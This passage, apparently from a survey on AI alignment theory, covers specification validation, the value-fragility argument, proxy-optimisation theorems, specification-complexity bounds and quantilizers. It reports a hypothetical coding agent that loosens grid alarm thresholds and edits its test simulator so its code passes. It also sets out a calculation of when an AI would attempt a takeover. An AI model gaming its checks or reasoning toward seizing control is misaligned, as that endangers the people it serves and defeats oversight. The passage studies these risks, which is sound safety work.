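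Designers can also *prove consequences* of the statement and check whether they are acceptable. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single command could leave the counter at any value. An engineer might expect the grid specification from the first section, "no region loses supply for longer than one minute", to imply that every region has power for at least 23 hours a day. The attempted proof would fail, and the verifier could return the rotating fifty-second cuts as a counterexample, since with ten regions each would lose 2.4 hours a day.

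One consequence to look for is a contradiction, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a program that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The check was prompted by a formal statement about the Fresnel integrals. A translation of the Lean back into English had seemed faithful, yet two of the assumptions could not both be true. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts that engineers have had similar checks for vacuous temporal formulas since 2001.

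Another approach is to *find cases where two versions of the statement differ*. The section on temporal logic gave two simple versions of the halt order:

G (halt → X stopped)

G (halt → X (stopped U released))

Given two formulas in linear temporal logic, a program can always find a history that satisfies one and violates the other, or prove that there is none. Two kinds of history distinguish the formulas here. If the controller stops for one step and restarts before the operators release it, only the first formula is true. If the operators order a halt and release the controller at the very next step, the second formula is true even if the controller never stopped, because "stopped until released" requires nothing of it after the release. An engineer can describe both cases to the operators in plain words and ask whether they are acceptable, so the operators don't have to read any logic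 and nobody has to know the right formula in advance.

Finally, *two people or models can formalise the same goal separately* and try to prove that the results agree. CLEVER used this method to score models, which worked badly, but the method was very good at finding mistakes. Comparing specifications exposed most of the 80 flawed references, while Claude's attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier automated test of the references on sample inputs had flagged 18.

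Separate formalisations can still share an error. In CLEVER, some of the few specifications that matched a flawed reference did so because they contained the same mistake. Language models may also share misreadings, as with the companies' written principles, and adding reviewers of the same kind doesn't remove that risk. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses a panel of language models to audit specifications and describes the panel's verdicts as "evidence rather than proof".

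### Validating "benefit humanity"

Each of these methods works less well for the goal "benefit humanity" than for a sorting program. Anyone can check whether a particular output is correctly sorted, but there is no such check for whether an outcome benefits humanity, and people disagree about many of the cases. There is also no reference to compare a specification with.

Reading a formal statement helps people check it only if they understand its terms. Anyone can read a statement as short as "maximise the sum of everyone's welfare", but nearly all the difficulty is in the definition of welfare. If that definition is a neural network, or a deliberation by simulated people, readers can't tell from the formula which outcomes would score highest.

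Examples are easy to collect for the clearest cases. Any acceptable specification should rank curing a disease above spreading it. Suppose people drew n situations at random and the specification agreed with their judgement in all of them. If it were wrong in a fraction p of situations, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a specification is wrong in a fraction p of situations, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly drawn situations falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. People who check 3,000 situations and find no errors can therefore be fairly confident that the specification is wrong in less than one situation in a thousand. But that applies only to situations like the ones they drew, and an AI system acting on the specification would choose its own. People's judgements about the examples also have to be right, and they are least sure of them where the examples are most unusual.

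Proving consequences of a specification carries over better, because people can agree about a consequence without agreeing about the whole goal. If someone could show that a proposed definition of "benefit" ranked a world without people above the present one, almost everybody would reject it. This test can refute a specification but never confirm one, since each acceptable consequence removes only one objection. It also requires formal definitions of terms like "people". If the specification and the test share a faulty definition, the proof will succeed despite the error.

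Looking for cases where two candidates differ seems the most useful method, because it needs no reference answer. Suppose designers have a million candidate specifications and can always find a case that divides the remaining ones in half. Twenty answers would leave a single candidate, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. That candidate would be correct only if a correct specification was on the list and every answer was right. The designers would also need someone to give the answers, and the method has no way to decide whose answer counts when people disagree. For example, one candidate might add up everyone's welfare and another might put the worst-off first. The case that separates them could be a winter shortage in which cutting off one poor district spares ten others, and people will answer it differently.

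Independent formalisation has the same problem. Two teams that separately formalised "benefit humanity" would almost certainly produce different specifications, even if neither made an error. This happened with 13 of CLEVER's tasks, where the goal was a short description of a computer program. A person could resolve those differences by rewriting the description, but rewriting "benefit humanity" would mean choosing between moral views.

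"Do what the overseers intend" is easier to validate in one respect, because the overseers can answer questions. If two formulas for the halt order differ, the grid operators can say which one they meant. They may be tired or mistaken, or may never have thought about the case, but each answer is still evidence about the intentions the specification is supposed to describe.

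## The value-fragility argument

A specification can pass all these checks and still be slightly wrong. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a system with nearly the right goal can still produce a very bad outcome. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals in detail.

### Five steps and an example

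As people usually apply it to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. People value many different things, and no short formula covers them.
2. An intelligent system does not come to share these values just because it is intelligent.
3. Some of the values are essential, so a future that lacks one of them is worth almost nothing, however much it has of the rest.
4. Any goal that people write down or train into a system will get at least one essential value wrong.
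5. A powerful system will rearrange the world to suit the goal it has, and nobody will be able to put the missing value back.

Yudkowsky makes the first three claims in his post. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that the post contains no claim that anyone will build a system that maximises a fixed goal, so the last two steps need separate support.

For the first step, Arbital's *Complexity of value* relies on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake. It claims that nobody could encode this list in a page of Python, because the list has many entries and a program would also have to distinguish the valuable forms of each from the worthless ones. A definition of knowledge, for instance, would have to rank understanding a disease above memorising a telephone directory. Arbital admits that the claim can't be settled without a theory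 of what makes things valuable. According to LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, the claim matters because if the right goal took hardly more code than "make diamonds", building a good AI might not be especially hard, even though bad ones were possible.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of an essential value is boredom. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) he names three qualities, sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. Suppose a system maximises the total quality of everyone's experiences, and its designers forgot to specify that people want variety. If the best possible hour scores 10 and a thousand varied, excellent hours average 9.5, the varied hours total 9,500, while the best hour repeated a thousand times totals 10,000. The system would therefore give everyone the same hour for ever.

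The designers could add a penalty for repetition, but they would have to say what counts as repeating. People don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking. They do want to get bored with one level of a video game, and changing the shade of its pixels should not make it a new game, as MinibearRex (2013) explains in a summary of the essay.

One objection is that any intelligent system would need something like boredom, because a mind that never tried anything new would get stuck. Yudkowsky answers that a typical maximiser would explore only as long as exploring was useful, and would then repeat the best thing it had found. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a record of the comments on his post, he rated the chance of sharing the human kind of boredom as medium for an evolved alien species and low for an AI that maximises paperclips. The economist Robin Hanson asked him whether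 the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values. Yudkowsky replied that the path looks lucky only because people judge it by the values it gave them.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubts the fourth step. In the usual examples, someone spends an hour writing a description of value and forgets an item. A hundred people working for a hundred years might come much closer. Grace also expects a system that learns values from examples to make different, milder mistakes. A person who describes a face in words may forget to mention nostrils, but a modern image model mostly produces things that look like faces.

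A reader answered that a maximiser would search a learned model of morality for its errors. Gao and colleagues' measurements of over-optimised reward models give some support to both positions, since the true score rose before it fell. There is also some evidence that current systems are not close enough. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check.

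Grace also questions the last step. If one AI suddenly took over the world, its errors would be permanent. If AI systems instead became a growing part of a world that people could still change, the outcome would depend on whether people corrected errors faster than the systems gained influence. Corporations and political processes already push against broad human values, and laws and social pressure push back. Grace does not claim to know whether people would correct AI errors fast enough.

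### The same gap in every notation

Changing the formalism doesn't put a forgotten value back:

| Formalism | A goal that leaves out variety |
| --- | --- |
| Utility function | U = the total quality of everyone's experiences |
| Temporal logic | G good_experience |
| Reward function | R = the quality of the last hour |
| Written principles | "Give people the best experiences you can" |

The best hour, repeated for ever, meets each of these goals, and a verifier could prove that it does. A system that maximises U will seek out the repeated hour. The temporal formula is equally true of a varied life, so nothing pushes the system towards repetition. But the formula still allows repetition, so a guarantee based on it does too.

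Definitions that refer to people's judgement, such as coherent extrapolated volition or the robot that serves an unknown θ, don't list values, so they can't omit one in this way. They can still go wrong in other ways, for instance by using the wrong people's judgement or inferring it badly. An AI that extrapolated the wrong person's wishes very accurately would still leave out whatever that person didn't care about.

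### Leaving out one attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the case of the forgotten value as a theorem. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about, and people's utility U increases with each attribute. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world continuously until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about how the system does this.

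If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes, and score higher.

How bad that is depends on where the floors are. Suppose people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so that U = x + y. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. Optimising the proxy instead gives:

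| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the end | People's utility at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness can never exceed 4.33, however ugly the world becomes. The system therefore gives up ever more beauty for ever smaller gains.

The main theorem covers every case of this kind. Its condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that resources allow and that are at least as good as u, ignoring the floors, is *compact*. Roughly, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or makes it worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any level u and any attribute the proxy leaves out, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that optimisation takes utility down to u or below. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell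 show that the condition holds, under some technical assumptions, when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that each further unit of resources spent on it adds less utility than the last.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the source of the example above, Neth objects that the theorem doesn't specify where the floors are. With a floor of 0, a world that starts with 3 of each attribute falls from a utility of 6 to 4.25, but a world that starts with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. He also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If nothing can be worse than 0, every possible state is at least as good as 0, and the set of those states is unbounded. This excludes all the functions that the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction produces, because they run from 0 to 1. Yet squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change which states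 people prefer, so the system that counts only happiness still does the same damage.

Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if the proxy leaves out some attribute that is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. In the example, the best state without beauty has a utility of 4.25, so the condition holds if people start at 6 and fails if they start at 4. The condition requires only a ranking of states, not a measure of how much better one is than another.

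The tradeoff is a weaker conclusion, since Actual Balance shows only that things end up worse than today, perhaps slightly. Neither version gives a timescale, and neither theorem shows that any particular human value is essential. Someone who thinks beauty is pleasant but dispensable can accept the mathematics and still expect a future without it to be quite good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies. If the system holds every attribute that the proxy leaves out at its present value, a suitably chosen proxy can't mislead. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy. For example, in a world with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, a little extra resource adds four times as much utility when it goes to beauty as when it goes to happiness. People would therefore tell the system to raise beauty, and switch it off when the two were equal. This works if the system wastes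 nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Neth points out that people would have to measure every attribute to do this, and that they used a proxy because they couldn't.

### A catastrophic goal that passes its test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) deals with goals much closer to the right one. In its scenario, people's value function f assigns a number to each state of the world, and training leaves an AI with a value function g. The developers can't make g equal to f, but they can ensure that it passes some test of similarity before they deploy the system. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues ask whether g can pass the test and still be disastrous.

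To answer it without assuming a particular kind of AI, Cross and colleagues define an *optimiser* as any rule that takes a target g, a starting probability for each state and a level of power k, and returns new probabilities such that:

- with k = 0, nothing changes;
- raising k never lowers the average value of g;
- as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its highest value, and the average value of g approaches that maximum.

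One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k·g) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

A value function g is *catastrophic* for f if, for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities, the average value of f falls to its minimum as k grows. If g only guarantees that the average ends up at or below some number η, it is *η-catastrophic*. A goal that ruins the world under most optimisers but not all does not count as catastrophic.

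In their railway example, an AI controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. Going straight is fastest, and the trains crash if both turn.

| State | Value to people | Value to the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees exactly with people about three states out of four, so it passes any test that allows disagreement on a quarter of states. If the four states start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimiser with the AI's values has these effects:

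| Power k | Chance of a crash | Average value to the AI | Average value to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At low power the AI is barely worse than chance, and someone who watched it briefly might notice nothing wrong.

The general result concerns a world with a finite number of states, |X|, and a test that allows g to differ from f on at most a fraction β of them. If people regard no state as perfect, meaning that f never reaches 1, a catastrophic g can pass exactly when

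β ≥ 1/|X|

We can build one by setting the value of the state that people like least to 1 and leaving the other values alone. If β is any smaller, only f itself can pass the test. The railway has four states, but a junction with 20 switches has 2²⁰, or about a million. By the rule of thumb from the last section, testers would need more than three million random checks without an error to show that the error rate is below one in a million, so checking every state would take fewer checks.

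If people do regard m states as perfect, and f takes at least three different values, the threshold is higher. A catastrophic g can then pass only if β ≥ (m + 1)/|X|, because g has to lower the value of every perfect state as well as raise that of the worst one. If people gave "both go straight" a value of 1, the railway's threshold would rise from a quarter to a half. An optimiser could still choose the crash below that threshold. An AI that gave 1 to both that state and the crash would not count as catastrophic, because some optimisers would choose to go straight, even though others would choose the crash.

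### The thin spike

The physical world is closer to a continuous space than to a list of states. Cross and colleagues represent it by n numbers between 0 and 1, which could be the positions of atoms in a box. Both value functions, f and g, are continuous, and each reaches 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere. The developers pick states at random, and g passes if the chance that it differs from f by more than a tolerance α is less than β.

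However small α and β are, and whatever f is, a catastrophic g can pass. The proof constructs one:

1. Start from f and trim its extremes, so that no state scores below a small number λ or above 1 − λ. If λ is at most half of α, this changes every score by less than the tolerance.
2. Pick a state b that people value at 0, and add a narrow cone that rises to 1 exactly at b. This is the spike.
3. Pick some other state and add a similar cone that falls to 0, so that g uses the whole range.
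4. Shrink the cones until the chance that a random check lands in either is below β.

Because b is now the only state with a value of 1, a powerful enough optimiser moves nearly all the probability to states near b, which people value at close to 0. If a single number describes the world, β is 0.001 and the checks are evenly spaced, each cone can extend at most 0.00025 on either side of its peak.

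In a world with many dimensions, a spike can be wide and random checks will still almost never land in it. With 100 dimensions, a ball around the world's centre can extend almost half the world's width in every direction and still take up less than one part in 10⁶⁹ of the volume. Adding the worst state to the list of checks would prevent only the most extreme result, since a spike right beside that state could still bring the outcome arbitrarily close to 0.

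These theorems show which goals *can* pass, but they give no probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their spiked function not particularly natural and expecting the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. This is the most important reply to the theorems. Networks do have blind spots of roughly this kind, since invisible changes to a photograph can make an image classifier confident of a wrong label, but that is different from assigning the highest value of all to the single worst possible state.

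"Not natural" is hard to quantify. Evidence suggests that trained networks tend towards simple functions, so one could treat a g with a longer program as less probable. But program length depends on the programming language, and Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can make the probability of a given function arbitrarily large or small. An estimate would need the language that matches how real training behaves, and nobody has identified it.

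Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a different reason to expect bad goals in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases it, knowing that evolution or training data shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. This would make large errors common outside the conditions of training, with no need for a spike. Joe Carlsmith disputes one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*

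### The right values with the wrong weights

Neither result covers a common kind of mistake, in which the specification includes everything people care about but weighs it wrongly. Cross and colleagues studied proxies with this flaw, as Neth had suggested. They call g a *tradeoff proxy* if it rises with every attribute that f rises with.

Suppose a grid controller divides supply between homes (a) and factories (b) within the limit a² + b² ≤ 100. The operators' true value is 2a + b.

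| What the controller maximises | Homes | Factories | Value to the operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a + b, the correct weights | 8.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 2a + 1.1b | 8.8 | 4.8 | 22.3 |
| a + 2b | 4.5 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| The worst function that rises with both | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All these outcomes lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a value of η or less. For every frontier state they can construct a function, sometimes a contorted one, that has its maximum there. In one of their examples, an AI restaurant manager cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and ends up serving as many bad meals as it can. A total catastrophe is possible only if some state neither beats any other state on every attribute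 nor is beaten by one. They consider such a state possible but not very natural.

The second row of the table fits the view of philosophers who deny that slight misalignment leads to disaster. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned by most definitions, but nobody has reason to fear it. A disaster would require a much more misaligned AI, such as one that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or one that values another goal so highly that it outweighs that harm. He thinks the usual examples of trained systems with faulty goals fall far short of this. Likewise, a 10% error in one of the grid's weights reduces the value by less than 0.1%.

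### Fragile to which errors?

An AI can be "slightly" wrong by disagreeing about one state in a million or by having one weight 10% too high, and these two errors lead to completely different results. Turner argues that this is why debates about whether value is fragile keep repeating without being resolved. In his view, fragility measures how sensitive the outcome is to a change in the goals of whoever steers the future. The question can be answered only after someone specifies which changes are possible and how those goals turn into outcomes.

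The theorems bear him out, because each one fixes a kind of error and gets a different answer. One kind is almost harmless. Suppose g differs from f by at most ε in *every* state, instead of in most of them. The AI picks the state it scores highest. The state people like best gets a score from the AI of at least max f − ε, so the state the AI picks must score at least that much too, and its value to people is at most ε below its score. So people get at least

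max f − 2ε

On the railway, with ε = 0.1, the AI could rate both going straight and the single turn by train 2 at 0.8. It might then choose the turn, which is worth 0.7 to people, but it could never choose the crash.

A commenter on Turner's argument prefers to ask which measures of distance make value fragile. Two goals that seem almost identical to people may be far apart in the terms an AI uses to describe the world, and nobody knows how to write down the human sense of "almost identical". This mismatch seems to be the harder problem for a designer, who can choose which weights to check but not which concepts the system has learned.

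Turner's other requirement concerns what happens after the error. An agent that maximises a flawed utility function may do enormous damage, while one that pursues the same function less intensely may do little. If the agent asks permission before doing anything drastic, people can still influence what it does, and their values continue to shape the future even though the agent's are imperfect. Turner also suggests that recommendation algorithms would have done less harm in a society that already managed such systems well.

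### Bad futures and takeovers

People often use the argument to help make the case that AI systems will seize power. Carlsmith separates the question of how good the future would be after a takeover from the question of whether a system would attempt one. Yudkowsky's post is directly relevant to the first question, but Carlsmith finds its relevance to the second less obvious.

Suppose an AI values a future it controls at 1, a failed takeover at 0, and a future people control at h. If it has no scruples about the methods, it expects to gain by attempting a takeover when its chance of success, p, is greater than h.

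| How much the AI likes a future that people control | Attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above |
| --- | --- |
| h = 0.99 | 99% |
| h = 0.5 | 50% |
| h = 0.01 | 1% |

If takeover is so easy that p is 0.999, even an AI that likes the human future almost as much as its own has something to gain from taking over, so fragility adds little to its incentive. Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning applies, up to a point, to an AI with excellent values. Fragility matters when takeover is difficult, and in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky's. If slightly different values lead to very different futures, the AI will see little value in the future people would build, so h is low and even a poor chance of success is worth taking. Carlsmith adds that an AI with many motives, some about how it acts rather than about results, might be content with a human future or unwilling to use the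 necessary means.

Thorstad makes a similar point. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a takeover, someone would have to show that AI systems will care so little about such things that they accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of their goals. The fragility theorems do not address this, because they assume that an optimiser's power grows without limit and describe what happens as it does.

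### What a proof about training would need

To guarantee against bad goals, a developer would have to prove that training avoids them, which requires a formal definition of "bad". Cross and colleagues define it in terms of f, the function nobody can write down. A less complete specification might be enough, such as a formal list of disasters that no acceptable goal would rank highest, though the list could omit a disaster.

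The proof would also need probabilities for the value functions that training produces. If a system passes the developers' test, the chance that its goal is bad satisfies

Pr(bad | passes) ≤ Pr(bad) / Pr(passes)

Suppose one training run in a million gives a bad goal and half of all runs pass the test. Then at most one passing system in 500,000 has a bad goal. The test does little to improve this figure if the bad goals are spikes, because they nearly always pass. The figure is therefore low only if Pr(bad) is low, and showing that requires a theory of what training tends to produce, which does not exist yet. The calculation also assumes that the finished system has a single, stable value function, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems will have one.

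A developer could try instead to show that g is within ε of f in every state. Tests at a limited number of points can achieve this if neither function can change too fast. Suppose that moving a distance d never changes f or g by more than K·d, that the two differ by at most ε₀ at every tested point, and that every state is within a distance r of some tested point. They then differ by at most

ε₀ + 2Kr

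everywhere. This rules out spikes that are too steep to fit between the tests. But in a world with 100 dimensions, counting distance as the largest difference in any one of them, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ tested points, about 10³⁰, just to put every state within a quarter of the world's width of one. A proof would therefore have to draw on something other than tests, such as the structure of the trained network, and it would still need people's judgements at every point it relied on.

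## How much a designer must specify, and whether models already know it

The theorems in the last section show that a bad goal can pass a test, but not how much information a designer would have to supply to rule bad goals out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate this amount in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. They argue that a sufficiently capable system would require far more bits than any designer could supply.

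Marklund and colleagues' argument covers *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system achieved them. A designer can use one to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find it, which is why they think the promise of superintelligence depends on such objectives. Their theorem does not apply to training a system to copy what doctors do, because that training scores the system's actions.

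### Two baselines and a threshold

In their model, the designer's true reward, r*, gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent never sees r*. It receives a proxy, r̂, which the designer fixes in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

- *Contemporary value* is the best average result of a policy that uses no information about either the environment or what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. It is useless but does little harm, so the world stays about as good as it was.
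- *Primordial value* is the best average result when the agent knows its environment perfectly but its objective carries no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot might maximise the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. It would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, and people would probably find little of value there.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold. The threshold can lie anywhere between the contemporary value and half a standard deviation above the primordial value, using the standard deviation of the results at the primordial value.

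Marklund and colleagues' main example is a power grid. A coding agent maintains the grid's software, and its objective depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses an alarm threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent that made random changes would be much safer, because it would struggle to get any change accepted. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

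The same researchers revised the second baseline in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026). They call the old version problematic because it depends on what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve, which is not obvious, and replace it with *orthogonal value*, the value of a history that is unrelated to people's wishes and has the simplest possible description. They illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. Twelve characters of Python can describe a world of a billion cells, each filled at random from 440 types of block. Such a world almost certainly contains neither a city nor anything the player would detest, so orthogonal value is far better than the worst case.

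The degree of a catastrophe is then how far the agent has moved the world's value from what it would have been without the agent towards orthogonal value. If the grid would be worth 1 without the agent and orthogonal value is 0, an agent that leaves it worth 0.3 has undone 70% of the benefit. The revision would not change the calculations below. Under the assumptions of the March theorem, any outcome chosen without reference to people's wishes has the same average value.

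### The specification-complexity theorem

Let q be the threshold and let b be the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that an agent that knew the environment and tried to bring the outcome about would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent performs at least as well as q, its proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

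I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(q, b) / p

D(q, b) = q · log₂(q/b) + (1 − q) · log₂((1 − q)/(1 − b))

D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability q and one that lands heads with probability b.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simple case. Suppose every outcome is either good or bad, and only one in a hundred is good. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the environment makes just one group attainable. On the grid, the groups could correspond to a million ways the winter might go. The designer does not know which group will be attainable when writing the objective, so the objective has to favour good outcomes in every group. Making the top-scoring outcome in a group good half the time, instead of one time in a hundred, takes about 2.3 bits, so doing this for all million groups takes about 2.3 million bits.

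| Threshold q | Unrelated-objective baseline b | Attainability p | D(q, b) in bits | Least information needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.5 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | One in a million | 499 | About 500 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One half | 2.3 | 4.7 bits |
| 0.5 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | One half | 499 | 998 bits |

Both of the large figures are attainable. A rater's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 comparisons in their measurements of over-optimisation. As plain text, 2.3 million bits would be about as long as a short novel, and 500 million bits is about 62 megabytes.

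### Where the large numbers come from

For Marklund and colleagues' coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. They think the designer would need a contingency plan listing millions or billions of these records, since any particular one is very unlikely to be attainable.

But D depends on how rare good outcomes are, and the length of a description matters only indirectly. If one outcome in a million is good, about twenty bits are enough to pick out a good one, however long its description is. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That is conceivable if every possible string of observations counts as an outcome, since nearly all such strings are gibberish. It is much less plausible if outcomes are recognisable states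 of the world, and the theorem does not determine which way to count.

The attainability term is even more sensitive. It depends on the most attainable outcome, so a single outcome that the agent can usually bring about makes the bound tiny, as the last two rows of the table show. If the designer describes outcomes coarsely enough, "the agent switches itself off and the operators carry on" might be such an outcome.

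The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good can infer nothing about the others. Real preferences have far more structure. For example, if a winter without blackouts is good, the same winter with one more email in the logs is also good. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem for outcomes grouped into known cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula is the same, except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell.

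Whether this reduces the bound depends on which outcomes are attainable together. Marklund and colleagues consider a deterministic environment in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than one outcome, and the bound stays in the millions. Suppose instead that each cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million. The chance that at least one of them is attainable is

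1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

and the bound for b = 0.01 falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Marklund and colleagues find it natural that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, but there are clear exceptions. Two logs that differ only in what one customer wrote are equally good for the grid. If the agent has no influence on what the customer writes, at most one of them is attainable.

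Another assumption is that what people want is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. But people have spent centuries making the outcomes they like easier to reach, for example by building power grids.

Even with these assumptions relaxed, a safe objective may be hard to specify. The theorem gives only the minimum information needed, and an objective with more than that could still contain one of the spikes that Cross and colleagues describe. But relaxing them shows that the values chosen for b and p, which have not been measured, are the main reason for concluding that no designer could supply enough information. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions against assuming too quickly that an incomplete specification is unsafe, since the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system.

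### Goldilocks and quantilizers

If the objective is bound to lack information, a designer can still limit how hard the system optimises it. Marklund and colleagues start from P₀, a random choice among the best policies that use no information. They then shift probability towards policies with high expected proxy scores, as the Boltzmann optimiser in the last section does, with λ as the optimisation pressure. They prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with at most that much information and a positive λ that let the agent do better than the contemporary value. Its main condition is some chance that the uninformed policies differ in how good they really are.

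This result is encouraging but weak. The theorem does not give the right λ, and the improvement may be tiny. The proof also uses a convenient proxy, a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus unrelated noise. In general, the first small increase in λ helps only if the proxy is positively correlated with the true value across the policies in P₀. In the railway example from the last section, the correlation was slightly negative.

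A *quantilizer* limits optimisation in a way that gives a guarantee for every proxy. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designer needs a distribution of actions, such as the plans human operators might make, weighted by how likely they are to make each one. A 10% quantilizer ranks these plans by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top 10%. It therefore picks any plan at most ten times as often as the operators would, so the expected harm from anything the proxy overlooks is at most ten times that of the operators' own plans.

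Suppose that one in 100,000 of the operators' plans leads to a national blackout, that the proxy ignores blackouts, and that its scores follow a bell curve. The designer then has this choice:

| The system picks from | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the operators' average | Highest possible chance of a blackout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All plans | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The best 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 10,000 |
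| The best 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The best 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 100 |
| The best 0.001% | 4.48 | Certain |

Each tenfold rise in the worst-case risk improves the score by less than the previous one, and the last row has no guarantee. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on worst-case risk does better.

Like a limit on KL divergence, the guarantee does not require anyone to describe the harm, but it does require the designer to believe that harm is rare under γ. *When to use quantilization* defends this by suggesting that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If building a maximiser would be very unusual under γ, a quantilizer also has little reason to build one to do its work, whereas an agent that only wanted a good-enough score might.

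A designer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing n plans from γ and choosing the one that scores highest, which is the best-of-n method that Gao and colleagues studied. This makes any plan at most n times as likely as it was under γ. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests that γ could come from a language model before reinforcement learning, if people trust it to predict safe behaviour.

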